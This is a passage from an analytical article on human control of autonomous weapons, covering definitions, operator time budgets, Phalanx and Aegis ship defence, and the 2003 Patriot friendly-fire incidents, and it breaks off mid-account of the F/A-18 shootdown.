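# Human control of fast autonomous weapons, and whether limits on machine learning in weapons can hold

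## What autonomous weapons are and how people control them

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Such weapons are older than modern AI. Some warships carry guns that shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for an order to fire, and some tanks carry launchers that do the same to rockets. Loitering munitions fly over an area and dive on a target when one appears. One of these, the Israeli Harpy, homes on enemy radar signals and dates from the early 1990s. In 2017 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting. According to *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a study by the International Committee of the Red Cross, 49 of these could select and attack targets on their own, and another 50 only recognised targets and left the decision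 to attack to people.

Most of these weapons have been used narrowly, to protect a ship, a base or a vehicle. They fire at objects, not people, and an operator watches them. The worry is about weapons that go beyond those limits, for instance by roaming over land in search of targets or attacking in swarms. Such weapons raise the practical question of how much control people can keep over a weapon that acts faster than they can judge, or out of their sight, and the political question of whether states can agree on limits and keep to them. These questions need separate answers, because a limit that is workable for a gun crew might still fail if no state trusts its rival to observe it.

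### Two definitions and a landmine

An engagement is one attack on one target. If a ship's gun fires at four missiles, it carries out four engagements, even if the crew only switched it to automatic. Much of the difficulty with autonomous weapons arises because one human decision can lead to many attacks.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, contains the most often quoted definition of an autonomous weapon: one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The ICRC, the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, uses similar wording, with "engage" meaning to apply force, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from October 2025 that it reissued in 2026. The ICRC also explains that the weapon's sensors measure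 something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed, weight or a radio signal, and the weapon strikes when the measurement fits a target profile, the general pattern that stands for a type of target. The person who activates the weapon therefore cannot know beforehand exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

The two definitions treat mines differently. An anti-vehicle mine buried in a road explodes under a heavy enough load. The ICRC considers it an autonomous weapon, though a crude one, because once a person has armed it, it responds to a target profile consisting only of weight on a sensor. The American directive, including its rules on testing and approving autonomous weapons, does not apply to mines. This difference is more of scope than of concept, since the Pentagon's law-of-war manual has described mines as "rudimentary autonomous weapons". People who cite decades of fairly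 safe use are usually thinking of missile defence at sea, but if mines count, the same class includes a weapon with a terrible record of killing civilians.

In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) call the shared core of these definitions the "standard view" and argue that it is too broad. Read literally, it covers trained attack dogs and even a chatbot that picks out people online and sends them propaganda. They would keep a broad base definition and then specify, for each debate, what the weapon attacks, which functions it performs alone and how far its autonomy goes. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn similarly argue in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026) that lawmakers should ask how autonomous a weapon is, not only whether it is autonomous.

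The directive already grades weapons to some extent. The everyday names in the table below refer to a person's place in the "loop" of decisions that leads to an attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these names to the official ones.

| US category | Everyday name | Who selects the target | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | Human in the loop | A person | No attack |
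| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | Human on the loop | The weapon | The attack goes ahead |
| Autonomous weapon without supervision | Human out of the loop | The weapon | The attack goes ahead, with nobody placed to stop it |

The line between the top row and the others can be hard to draw. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that a person has selected, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class of target or a model of tank. It is less clear how closely the group must stay together. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update* (2026) gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm then searches the area for individual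 tanks, it is doubtful that anyone has selected them, and the directive does not settle the question.

A weapon's category also depends on how people use it, not only on its hardware. Anduril, an American arms company, sells a drone called the Altius that can reportedly fly a whole mission by itself, including the attack. According to Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. Used this way, the Altius is a semi-autonomous weapon, but a change of orders or settings could move it into another row of the table.

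### Before, during and after

People exercise most of their control over an autonomous weapon before they activate it. Those planning its use choose the target profile, the area it may cover and how long it stays active. They also choose whether the weapon needs a person's permission to fire, fires unless someone stops it, or operates with nobody watching. In the ICRC's view, a commander must judge before activation whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes.

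Predicting what a weapon might encounter is feasible for a gun that covers a stretch of empty sea for ten minutes and reacts only to objects at missile speed. It is nearly impossible for a munition that spends six hours over a farming district looking for "vehicles", because nobody can list what might drive past. As a related safeguard, the American directive requires a weapon to finish its engagements within the time and area that the commander intended, or else break off or get further instructions from the operator.

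An operator controls a weapon during operation by approval or veto. An approval system fires only if the operator authorizes the attack, while a veto system fires unless the operator stops it. If the operator is overloaded, looking the wrong way, or cut off by jamming, an approval system lets the target go, which may allow an enemy missile through. A veto system in the same situation carries out an attack that no person has examined.

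After a strike, the unit compares what the weapon hit with what they meant it to hit, engineers correct the software, and investigators ask who should answer for any mistake. This cannot help anyone already hit, but it affects later strikes. The Department of Defense wants proof, before a weapon is fielded, that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The ICRC holds that responsibility stays with the people who planned, ordered or carried out the attack, and that they cannot transfer it to software. The principle is clear, but applying it depends on the earlier stages of control, because it is hard to fairly blame an officer for a strike the officer had no means of foreseeing. In the case of the scattered tanks, according to Just Security, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for an unlawful attack on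 one of them.

### What makes a veto useful

A stop button gives a person control of a weapon only if they can use it well. In 2019 the ICRC drew on experience with aircraft, industrial robots and self-driving cars to set out what this requires. The operator needs continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to step in, and a working way to stop the weapon. Stopping a distant drone requires a radio link, which an enemy will try to jam.

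Even an operator who has all of this may fail to use it. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without looking for evidence against it. The problem is worse when the machine is usually right, because each correct result gives the operator another reason not to check. The ICRC also describes a "moral buffer", where the operator comes to see the machine as responsible. Stopping the machine can also be dangerous. A pilot who takes over from an autopilot without knowing what the aircraft is doing can cause a crash, and a crew that switches off its missile defence during an attack may lose the ship.

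Time is the requirement that lends itself to arithmetic. Let N be the number of targets, t the seconds that one person needs to judge one target, k the number of operators who share the work, and T the time budget, which runs from the detection of a threat to the last moment at which anyone can stop it. People can judge every target only if

N × t / k ≤ T

Suppose that eight missiles approach a ship together, that a careful decision takes five seconds, and that two operators divide the missiles evenly. They need 8 × 5 / 2 = 20 seconds. If the time budget is 15 seconds, they can judge six of the eight. The other two either go unanswered or meet a response that no person has considered. (The numbers are invented, and the formula is kind to the operators: it assumes that they never duplicate work, never get tired and have nothing else to do.)

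Each term can be changed to meet the time budget, but each change has a drawback. Better radar lengthens T only if the target can be detected earlier, and a missile that skims the waves stays hidden behind the horizon until late. More operators raise k, though they then have to coordinate. Approving a whole group of targets at once reduces the number of decisions, which works as long as the group is uniform; an airliner among the targets would be attacked too. The easiest fix on paper is to shrink t. An operator with one second per target can still press the button but can hardly look for evidence that the machine is wrong, so automation bias can cause errors even when the inequality holds. Meeting the time budget is necessary for human judgement of each target, but far from sufficient.

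The ICRC suggested in 2019 that designers could build in an alert and a guaranteed pause before any attack. This seems reasonable for a munition that searches for parked vehicles, because a minute's delay makes little difference. But when a weapon is defending against a missile that arrives in 15 seconds, a pause long enough for a person to think may let the missile hit.

### Written rules and learned ones

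A target profile can be written by a programmer or learned from data. A hand-written profile lists the conditions for firing, such as the object moving within a certain range of speeds and along a certain kind of path. Existing air defence systems mostly work this way. An engineer with the code can work out what the weapon will do for any sensor reading, including readings that never came up in testing.

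Machine learning replaces the written conditions with software that developers fit to examples. They might collect many thousands of images, label which ones show a tank, and let an algorithm adjust the internal numbers of a neural network until its outputs match the labels. Developers want this because the network can cope with angles, shadows and partial views that a short list of rules could not handle. They know how the network scored on the images they tested, but they have no readable statement of what counts as a tank. If every tank in the training set stood on dry ground, the network may have learned to rely on the dry ground and could make mistakes in snow.

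Machine learning systems are least reliable in conditions unlike their training data, and in war an opponent creates such conditions on purpose. The ICRC cites research from 2018 in which a few small stickers caused an image recognition system to misclassify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, but testers still see only a sample of the conditions a weapon will encounter.

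A readable rule does not guarantee a good outcome. The ICRC separates knowing how a weapon works from knowing what will happen when someone uses it. People know that anything heavy enough will set off a buried mine, but they don't know whether the next heavy thing will be an army truck or a school bus. Learned target profiles add uncertainty about how the weapon itself will behave.

The timing of the learning also matters. Developers usually train a model, freeze it, test the frozen version and then deploy it. New data from the battlefield can go into the next version, and the Department of Defense requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the software on new data. The changed version then needs checking again to make sure the change has not weakened its safety features.

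A weapon that learns in the field keeps adjusting its software after activation, so the weapon that attacks is no longer quite the one that passed the tests. Lundgren and Wood think such a weapon almost certainly could not go through the testing militaries need before fielding a weapon. It would also face difficulty under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to examine whether a new weapon would be unlawful to use. Lundgren and Wood regard this narrow class as a sensible candidate for a ban in advance. The ICRC reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that a user who cannot foresee how the weapon will apply force cannot direct it at a military target, which probably makes the weapon indiscriminate by nature. These objections are strong, but they do not apply to a frozen model, which stays fixed after activation. People arguing about "machine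 learning in weapons" often fail to distinguish frozen models from those that keep learning.

### Legal duties and "meaningful human control"

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, puts three main duties on anyone who plans or carries out an attack. Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects, and sparing civilians as well as soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution means checking the target, choosing means that put fewer civilians at risk, giving a warning where possible, and calling the attack off if the facts turn out to be different.

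A warship or an incoming missile is a military object by its nature and remains one. A house is a lawful target only while an enemy uses it for a military purpose, and a soldier who surrenders is no longer a lawful target. A fixed target profile therefore works far better for warships than for houses or people, which is one reason the ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people. The treaty would also ban autonomous weapons whose workings and effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and would restrict all others. Proportionality is hard to judge even when the target is plainly military, because the number of civilians near a radar can change between activation and impact.

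"Meaningful human control" is the best-known name for the standard that weapons should meet, but people disagree about what it requires. Supporters mean that people must have enough knowledge, time and power over an attack to be responsible for it. Hua (2020) reports in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* that some supporters consider unpredictable, opaque weapons unlawful because no one can meaningfully control them.

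The United States avoids the phrase "meaningful human control" and instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not control it manually. The appropriate level of judgement varies with the weapon and the setting. The standard is deliberately vague, which makes it adaptable but also makes it hard to show that anyone has broken it. The word "meaningful" has the same weakness. In practice, the US and ICRC positions differ less than their wording suggests, because neither requires a person to approve every shot. The ICRC wants tight limits on targets, area and duration, along with supervision that can stop the weapon in time.

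Critics from the military side object to the word "control". Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that it suggests constant steering of simple machines and will fit less well as machines take on larger tasks. They prefer "command", in which the commander states a purpose, sets limits and an acceptable level of risk, and leaves the execution to others, as many Western armies already do with their own troops. (The expert group that discusses these weapons in Geneva has also changed its wording, to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".) But a commander can trust a lieutenant partly because the lieutenant understands the purpose of an order and can be tried for abusing it. A drone can do neither, which weakens the comparison with troops. Hepworth and colleagues themselves accept that machines only partly meet several of the principles behind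 this style of command.

Hua goes further and doubts that human control is always worth having. A weapon that learns might process more information than any operator, and developers might one day program it to minimize civilian harm. Requiring a person to approve each attack could then lead to more deaths. This is a serious challenge to anyone who values control only for its results, but it doesn't address the view that a person must answer for every killing. Even judged by results, the argument needs evidence that the weapon does better than people in real battle against an enemy trying to fool it, and a learned profile is hardest to test in those conditions.

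## Ship defence against missile salvos: Phalanx and Aegis

Ship defence is the clearest case in which waiting for a person to approve each shot could get people killed. In October 1967 two Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet-designed Styx missiles. Until then, according to the naval-history website NavWeaps, navies had prepared mainly for attacks by piloted aircraft. A small missile flying low and fast was much harder to stop, and even a minor navy could afford the boats that launched it.

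The US Navy still relies on two systems developed in response to this problem. Phalanx is a gun that covers the last few kilometres around a ship. The Navy first installed it on an aircraft carrier in 1980. Aegis is a combat system that links a ship's main radar to its weapons and covers a far larger area. Both can fire without human approval. Phalanx's firing rules are mostly built in, whereas an Aegis crew can set many of its own.

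### One engagement by a Phalanx gun

A Phalanx mount carries a six-barrelled 20 mm gun, a search radar, a tracking radar and a computer. According to the US Navy fact sheet *MK 15* (2021), no other deployed gun or missile of its kind searches for, evaluates, tracks and fires on targets, then checks for a kill, all by itself. A sailor in the combat information centre, the room where officers run a battle, switches the gun on and puts it in automatic mode.

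The search radar turns 90 times a minute and picks up an approaching object at about 10 nautical miles, or 18.5 km. The computer starts a track, which is a running estimate of the object's position, speed and heading, and puts it through three tests:

- Is the object getting closer? The computer discards anything that is moving away.
- Could the object still turn and hit the ship, given its heading and speed?
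- Does its speed lie between a minimum and a maximum? The operator can adjust both limits by hand.

The computer treats any object that passes all three tests as a threat. It does not check for the coded radio signal that identifies friendly aircraft, so a friendly jet that flies towards the ship at the wrong speed can also pass.

At about 5 miles the tracking radar locks on, and the computer ranks the object against any other threats. At about 2 miles the gun opens fire, at up to 4,500 rounds a minute. While it fires, the radar tracks both the missile and the bullets, and the computer measures the gap between them and corrects the gun's aim to close it. The bullets contain no explosive. They either set off the warhead or tear the missile's skin, and the rush of air then breaks the missile apart.

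The gun stops firing when the missile vanishes from the radar or suddenly changes speed and direction, as a disintegrating missile does. It then turns to the next threat on the list, which can hold six. A full magazine of 1,550 rounds lasts just under 21 seconds at the highest rate of fire, and then the crew has to reload.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) notes that Phalanx has a manual override, so people can interrupt this sequence. In automatic mode, it is therefore an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. People can also keep the gun in manual control, where it fires only when they order it to.

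The target profile is very simple, consisting only of distance, heading and speed. An officer who knows these three tests can say in advance what sort of object will trigger the gun, but the tests do not identify what the object is.

### Rules that an Aegis crew sets in advance

Aegis has to handle many more targets at once than Phalanx. The US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes a system automated from detection to kill, with a radar that can track more than 100 targets while also searching for new ones and guiding missiles. A central "command and decision" computer connects those tracks to the ship's weapons.

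The crew controls this automation through what the Navy calls doctrine. In the military, the word usually means general teaching about how to fight, but here it means rules that the crew enters into the combat system. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for ships' combat-system manuals, explains that people enter doctrine by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions" to threats and surroundings. These rules can determine which weapon to use and how many shots to fire, and they can vary with the ship's readiness, its rules of engagement and the weather. Under a hypothetical rule, the system would fire two interceptors at any object that approaches from the east, below 50 m, at more than 250 m/s, and sends no friendly signal.

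The same specification distinguishes manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes, though the exact boundaries differ between combat systems. Broadly, in manual mode people carry out each step of an engagement, using tracks that the computer supplies. In semi-automatic mode the software matches a weapon to a threat and prepares the shot for a person to approve. In automatic mode the software engages any track that fits the doctrine, and the crew can only veto the engagement.

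The automatic mode is for raids large enough to overwhelm the operators, according to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), by the Washington defence think tank CNAS. Crews can quickly return the system to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the airspace the ship defends.

Doctrine lets officers make many of their judgments before an attack, when they have time to check where civilian air routes run. They can write a narrow rule for a busy strait and a broad one for the open ocean. But someone still has to decide when a raid has become too big for people to handle. Officers who wait until missiles appear lose scarce seconds switching to automatic mode, but switching early may leave the ship in that mode for hours while ordinary traffic passes by.

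### Eight missiles over the horizon

How scarce those seconds are depends largely on the curve of the Earth. Take a radar antenna 20 m above the water and a missile flying 5 m above it. The sea hides the missile until the line between the two clears the horizon, at a distance of roughly

d = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

with d in kilometres and the two heights in metres. (On a globe without air the factor would be 3.57, which comes from the square root of twice the Earth's radius. The atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downwards, and engineers allow for this by treating the Earth as a third larger, which gives 4.12.) Here the distance is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 km.

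The table shows how long a missile takes to reach the ship from there and from three points in the Phalanx sequence, at two speeds. The slower speed, 300 m/s, is just under the speed of sound. *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) gives a similar speed, roughly 1,100 km/h, for the cruise missiles of the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The faster speed, 900 m/s, represents a supersonic missile.

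| Distance from the ship | What happens | Time left at 300 m/s | Time left at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 km | The missile clears the radar horizon | 92 s | 31 s |
| 18.5 km | The Phalanx search radar picks it up | 62 s | 21 s |
| 9.3 km | The tracking radar locks on | 31 s | 10 s |
| 2 km | The gun can reach it | 7 s | 2 s |

If eight missiles clear the horizon together and one officer spends ten seconds judging each, the decisions take 80 seconds, not counting any interceptor's flight time. Against the slower missiles, this just fits inside the 92-second time budget, but the last missile is only 3.6 km away by the last decision, leaving no time for another interceptor if the first misses. Against the faster missiles, the officer has time to decide on only two, because by the end of the third decision the remaining missiles are about 600 m from the ship.

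Adding officers does not always cut the time proportionally, because the missiles may not divide evenly among them. With three officers, at least one must judge three of the eight missiles, which takes 30 of the 31 seconds. Four officers would finish in 20 seconds, with the missiles still 10 km away. A taller mast adds little time, because detection distance grows only with the square root of antenna height. An antenna at 40 m can detect the missile at 35 km, which gains about eight seconds against the faster missile.

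For a radar on an aircraft at 3,000 m, the same formula puts the horizon for that missile at about 235 km, which is more than four minutes of flight even at 900 m/s. The common claim that missiles are too fast for human judgement therefore holds for a frigate on its own, but much less for a ship with a radar plane overhead to detect the missile and relay the data. How much control people can keep depends partly on how much a navy spends on early warning.

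The gun leaves less time for a human decision. A ten-second judgement takes longer than even the slower missile needs to cross the gun's range, so an officer cannot wait until the target is in range to decide. The officer could approve the shot earlier, while the missile is still a track on the screen. For one subsonic missile, that leaves about 55 seconds between detection and 2 km, which is plenty. Against eight, automatic mode is the only way to fire at all of them in turn, and even then the gun becomes the limit. If each kill takes three seconds of firing, a gun with a 2 km range can deal with two of the slower missiles before the others arrive, so removing the person from the sequence does not save a ship from a large salvo that has got past its longer-range interceptors.

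### Accidents and interceptions

The deadliest failure in the history of Phalanx occurred in 1987, when an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx was in standby mode, according to NavWeaps, and the crew had not armed the decoy launchers either. Nobody can know whether the gun would have stopped both missiles, but the case shows that people can err by holding a weapon back as well as by letting it fire.

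The opposite error occurred on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War. The battleship USS *Missouri* launched chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material that draws missiles away. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS *Jarrett*, was in automatic mode and fired a short burst at the cloud. An estimated four rounds struck the *Missouri*, two to three miles away, and one went through a guest cabin, but nobody was hurt. The US Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* says this happened during a real attack, in which a British destroyer shot down an Iraqi Silkworm missile.

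The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* gives a different account, in which the Silkworm came before dawn, too far from the *Jarrett* for the ship's gun to fire. The accident followed in the afternoon, when another British ship, HMS *Exeter*, warned of a missile after its crew saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up. If that is right, there was no missile that afternoon, and a human false alarm led to the chaff that set off the gun. The Pentagon attributes the burst to a malfunction but gives no cause. A drifting cloud should fail the speed test, and neither account explains why this one passed. The gun's three rules were simple and readable, but nobody had foreseen that they would produce this shot.

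On 4 June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* shot down a US Navy A-6 attack aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both aviators ejected, and the *Yugiri* picked them up. A Japanese navy official first suspected a mechanical fault. The later inquiry, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996), blamed the gunnery officer for ordering fire before anyone had contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and the captain for not noticing the mistake. According to NavWeaps, the gun was in manual control and its radar had locked onto the aircraft instead of the target behind it. The case fits better as a warning about human approval than as an argument against autonomous weapons, which is how people sometimes use it, because the officer had the power to decide and, in an exercise, presumably the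 time to check.

Phalanx had its best-known success on 30 January 2024. A Houthi anti-ship missile came within a nautical mile of the destroyer USS *Gravely* in the Red Sea before the gun destroyed it, a defence official confirmed to Ziezulewicz (2024) in *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*. At the speed Tollast gives, the missile was about six seconds from the ship. US destroyers had stopped earlier Houthi missiles at eight miles or more, according to officials cited in *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*, a CNN story republished by Style Magazine. This was the first time since those interceptions began that a ship had needed the gun. The defence official would not tell Ziezulewicz why the longer-range weapons had not stopped the missile, but denied that Houthi attacks had become more sophisticated.

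Practice firings against target drones have killed people. In 1983 the Phalanx on USS *Antrim* engaged a drone, and debris from the drone killed a civilian instructor aboard the ship. In 1989 the gun on USS *El Paso* fired again at a drone that was already falling and hit the bridge of USS *Iwo Jima*, killing an officer. Phalanx has been at sea for more than forty years, but it seldom fires in combat, so its long service is weak evidence of its reliability in combat. The land version has been used in combat more often. The US Army sent it to Iraq in 2005 to shoot down rockets and mortar shells, and by 2008 its manufacturer credited it with defeating 105 attacks. At an expert meeting recorded in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), a speaker reported no incidents of civilian harm from this system in 11 years.

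### Why many critics make an exception

Campaigners who want a treaty on autonomous weapons have mostly not objected to systems like Phalanx. In *Increasing complexity*, written for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, Kayser and Pletsch (2023) give three reasons why these weapons have caused less concern. They stay in one place, so the user knows roughly where the weapon will strike. The user is also there to notice changes and can switch the weapon off. Finally, their target profiles are fixed and simple, so the user can understand what will trigger the weapon.

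Amoroso and Tamburrini set out the exception more formally in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They propose that a person choose every target by default, and that any looser arrangement require an internationally agreed exception. They would accept a human supervisor with a veto where a weapon defends a site or vehicle with people in it, as Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS do. They rule out weapons that operate without supervision. American policy makes a similar exemption for supervised defence against sudden or overwhelming attacks.

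The targets also matter, because shooting down a missile protects the people it would have hit. One participant at the ICRC's meeting argued that such weapons should not count as lethal, since they attack only objects.

The veto is the weak part of the case. Participants at the same meeting asked whether these weapons leave a person enough time to intervene. A speaker replied that the land-based gun ran only for limited periods. That limits how long the danger lasts, but it doesn't show that anyone could stop a mistaken shot. On the figures above, the supervisor of a Phalanx has perhaps a minute to examine a single subsonic missile and almost no time for any one missile in a salvo. A crew member with a stop button helps when traffic is light, but adds very little during a salvo, which is the attack navies bought the weapon to counter. The exception therefore has to rest on the choices people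 make before they switch the gun on, above all on a narrow profile and a short range.

### Drones, missiles and merchant ships

The critics' conditions fit a warship alone at sea with a missile coming at it, but in recent fighting destroyers have faced many missiles and drones, sometimes while protecting merchant ships. USS *Carney* carried out 51 engagements in six months of its 2023–24 deployment, mostly against missiles and drones that the Houthis fired at commercial and military ships (Navy Times, 2024). In 2026, during the American campaign against Iran, USS *Spruance* destroyed twelve drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles (Bahtic, 2026, *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East*), and USS *Frank E. Petersen Jr.* fought off scores of Iranian missiles and drones (Hlad, 2026, *After 40 days of combat, Navy destroyer returns home*). The US Navy describes single passages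 through the Bab el-Mandeb strait in which drones, ballistic missiles and cruise missiles all attacked destroyers that were also there to protect merchant traffic.

The simple profile works least well for drones. Very little besides a missile flies towards a warship at 300 m/s a few metres above the waves, but a propeller-driven drone might fly at 50 m/s, which is also a normal speed for a helicopter or light aircraft. If a crew lowers the gun's minimum speed to catch drones, those aircraft will also meet the speed requirement for a target. The newest version of Phalanx adds a camera-like sensor for drones, helicopters and small boats, which can help an operator see what is there, but only if there is time to look.

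An operator usually has time to judge each drone before it arrives. At 50 m/s, a drone needs more than nine minutes to cover 28 km. If twelve drones and four subsonic missiles appear together and one officer takes ten seconds to judge each, all sixteen take 160 seconds, far more than the 92 available before the missiles arrive. But if the computer sorts the tracks by arrival time, the officer can judge the missiles in the first 40 seconds and still have more than seven minutes for the drones. A crew may spot small drones late because they reflect little radar energy, but even at 5 km a drone is 100 seconds away, which is enough time for ten decisions. Speed alone therefore seldom justifies automatic fire at slow drones, though a swarm of several dozen might, as might the crew's exhaustion after weeks of attacks.

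The argument from machine targets assumes that the weapon hits only what it is supposed to hit, and civilian traffic weakens that assumption. Aegis crews have shot down an Iranian airliner and, more recently, an American jet that they took for an anti-ship missile, as CNAS and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* recount. Phalanx bullets that miss can travel about 5.5 km, well beyond the range at which they reliably hit. The *Missouri*, a friendly ship, was hit at about that distance, and in a shipping lane the bullets could as easily hit a tanker. The Army's land version fires rounds that destroy themselves in the air so that live ammunition does not fall on people below.

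The gun is predictable because its danger area is small and moves with the ship and crew, so "fixed place" is not quite the right description. Aegis interceptors reach much further, over water and airspace that the crew cannot see from the deck. Operators of the land-based gun handle a similar problem by constantly entering the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft into the computer, which works out zones where the gun may fire. This works as long as the information is current and the aircraft keep to their routes, which is hard to count on in a war.

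Protecting other ships stretches the exception further. Phalanx does not engage anything that could not hit its own ship, so it does little to protect a merchant vessel 3 km away. Aegis can defend that vessel, but only if the crew allows it to engage objects that are not coming at the destroyer, and that broader rule covers more innocent traffic. It can also be hard to tell which ship an attacker is aiming at. In December 2023 USS *Mason* shot down a drone that was heading towards it, but officials were not sure that the ship was the target (Correll, 2023, *USS Mason takes down drone for at least the second time*). Destroying the drone was reasonable either way, but if there were the same doubt about a small unidentified plane, the crew would need to radio it and check again before firing.

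The crew's presence still matters a great deal, because the people nearest the weapon know most about its surroundings. But they are also the people who die if it fails to fire. Captains know from the *Stark* that leaving the gun in standby can be fatal, so a crew under attack has strong reason to leave it in automatic and accept some risk to others nearby.

The exemption is sound when a ship fires at a fast missile aimed at the ship itself, but considerably weaker for slow drones and for the defence of a wider area. The same ship can face both situations within an hour, so an exemption that lists Phalanx or Aegis by name covers too much. A rule based on the kind of target would work better. For example, a crew could allow automatic fire only at objects faster than 200 m/s and require approval for anything slower. Airliners fly faster than that, so the rule would also need limits on height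 and course. An attacker who discovered the threshold could send missiles in just below it, but at 200 m/s they would take 138 seconds to arrive from the horizon, enough time for one officer to judge thirteen of them.

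## The Patriot friendly-fire incidents of 2003

Asking an officer to approve fire at slower targets helps only if the officer is likely to notice a mistake. The invasion of Iraq in 2003 was a hard test of this for the Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft from the ground. Within eleven days, Patriot units shot down two friendly jets, killing the three people aboard, and an American pilot fired on a Patriot radar.

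A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and launchers, and it reports to a battalion headquarters. In *Patriot Wars*, the engineering psychologist John Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the system to describe its two modes. In semi-automatic mode a person must approve each shot, while in automatic mode the crew can only veto it. The modes on an Aegis ship work in much the same way.

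### The Tornado, 23 March

At 2.48 in the morning, a British Tornado jet with two airmen aboard was starting its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew on the ground was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. The symbol on their screen meant that such a missile was coming straight at them. The battery sent out the coded radio query called IFF (identification friend or foe), which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no answer. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen instantly.

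A person authorised the shot in this case, which critics of autonomous weapons often cite. The battery was in semi-automatic mode, according to Scharre (2016) in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. The crew had a minute to deal with one target, whereas a ship's officer may have only a few seconds for each missile in a raid. However, the crew had no information that contradicted the screen.

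Several faults had kept that information from the crew. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide and were so broad that a jet coming in to land could meet them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have matched the known Iraqi threat. The Tornado's IFF had failed, most likely because it lost power, and the cockpit may have shown no warning. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted IFF code, but nobody had loaded those codes at the battery. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and had a poor picture of the airspace around them.

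The crew were the last people who could have prevented the shot. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews had learned to fire early and trust the system, and their training had focused more on recognising threats than on spotting false alarms. Waiting would also have been risky, since a real anti-radiation missile would have hit them. The Pentagon news story *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired within the rules and in "perceived self-defense". That seems fair to the crew, but it also means that people could follow the rules and still shoot down a friendly jet on a routine approach.

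### The F-16, about a day later

In the next friendly-fire incident, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it. Nobody died, according to Scharre. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the pilot's side had mistaken the battery for an enemy missile system. Fox News reported that the Patriot had been tracking the jet by mistake.

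The Board's full report is classified, and its public summary leaves out how the Patriot had categorized the F-16 and how long the pilot had to decide. The pilot could have prevented the strike by holding fire, and perhaps the Patriot crew could have prevented it by dropping the track. The pilot had good reason not to wait, since a Patriot had killed two airmen the day before. The decision to attack the radar was made by the pilot, not an automatic weapon, but it was based on a warning that the pilot could not check in time. The Patriot crew had been in a similar position.

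### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch, so they put the launchers on standby but left the batteries in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The computer could still pick a target, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference, possibly caused by an unusual arrangement of the units' radars. The tactical director, who was running the battle from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a shot, and either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. When the first launcher became ready, it fired.

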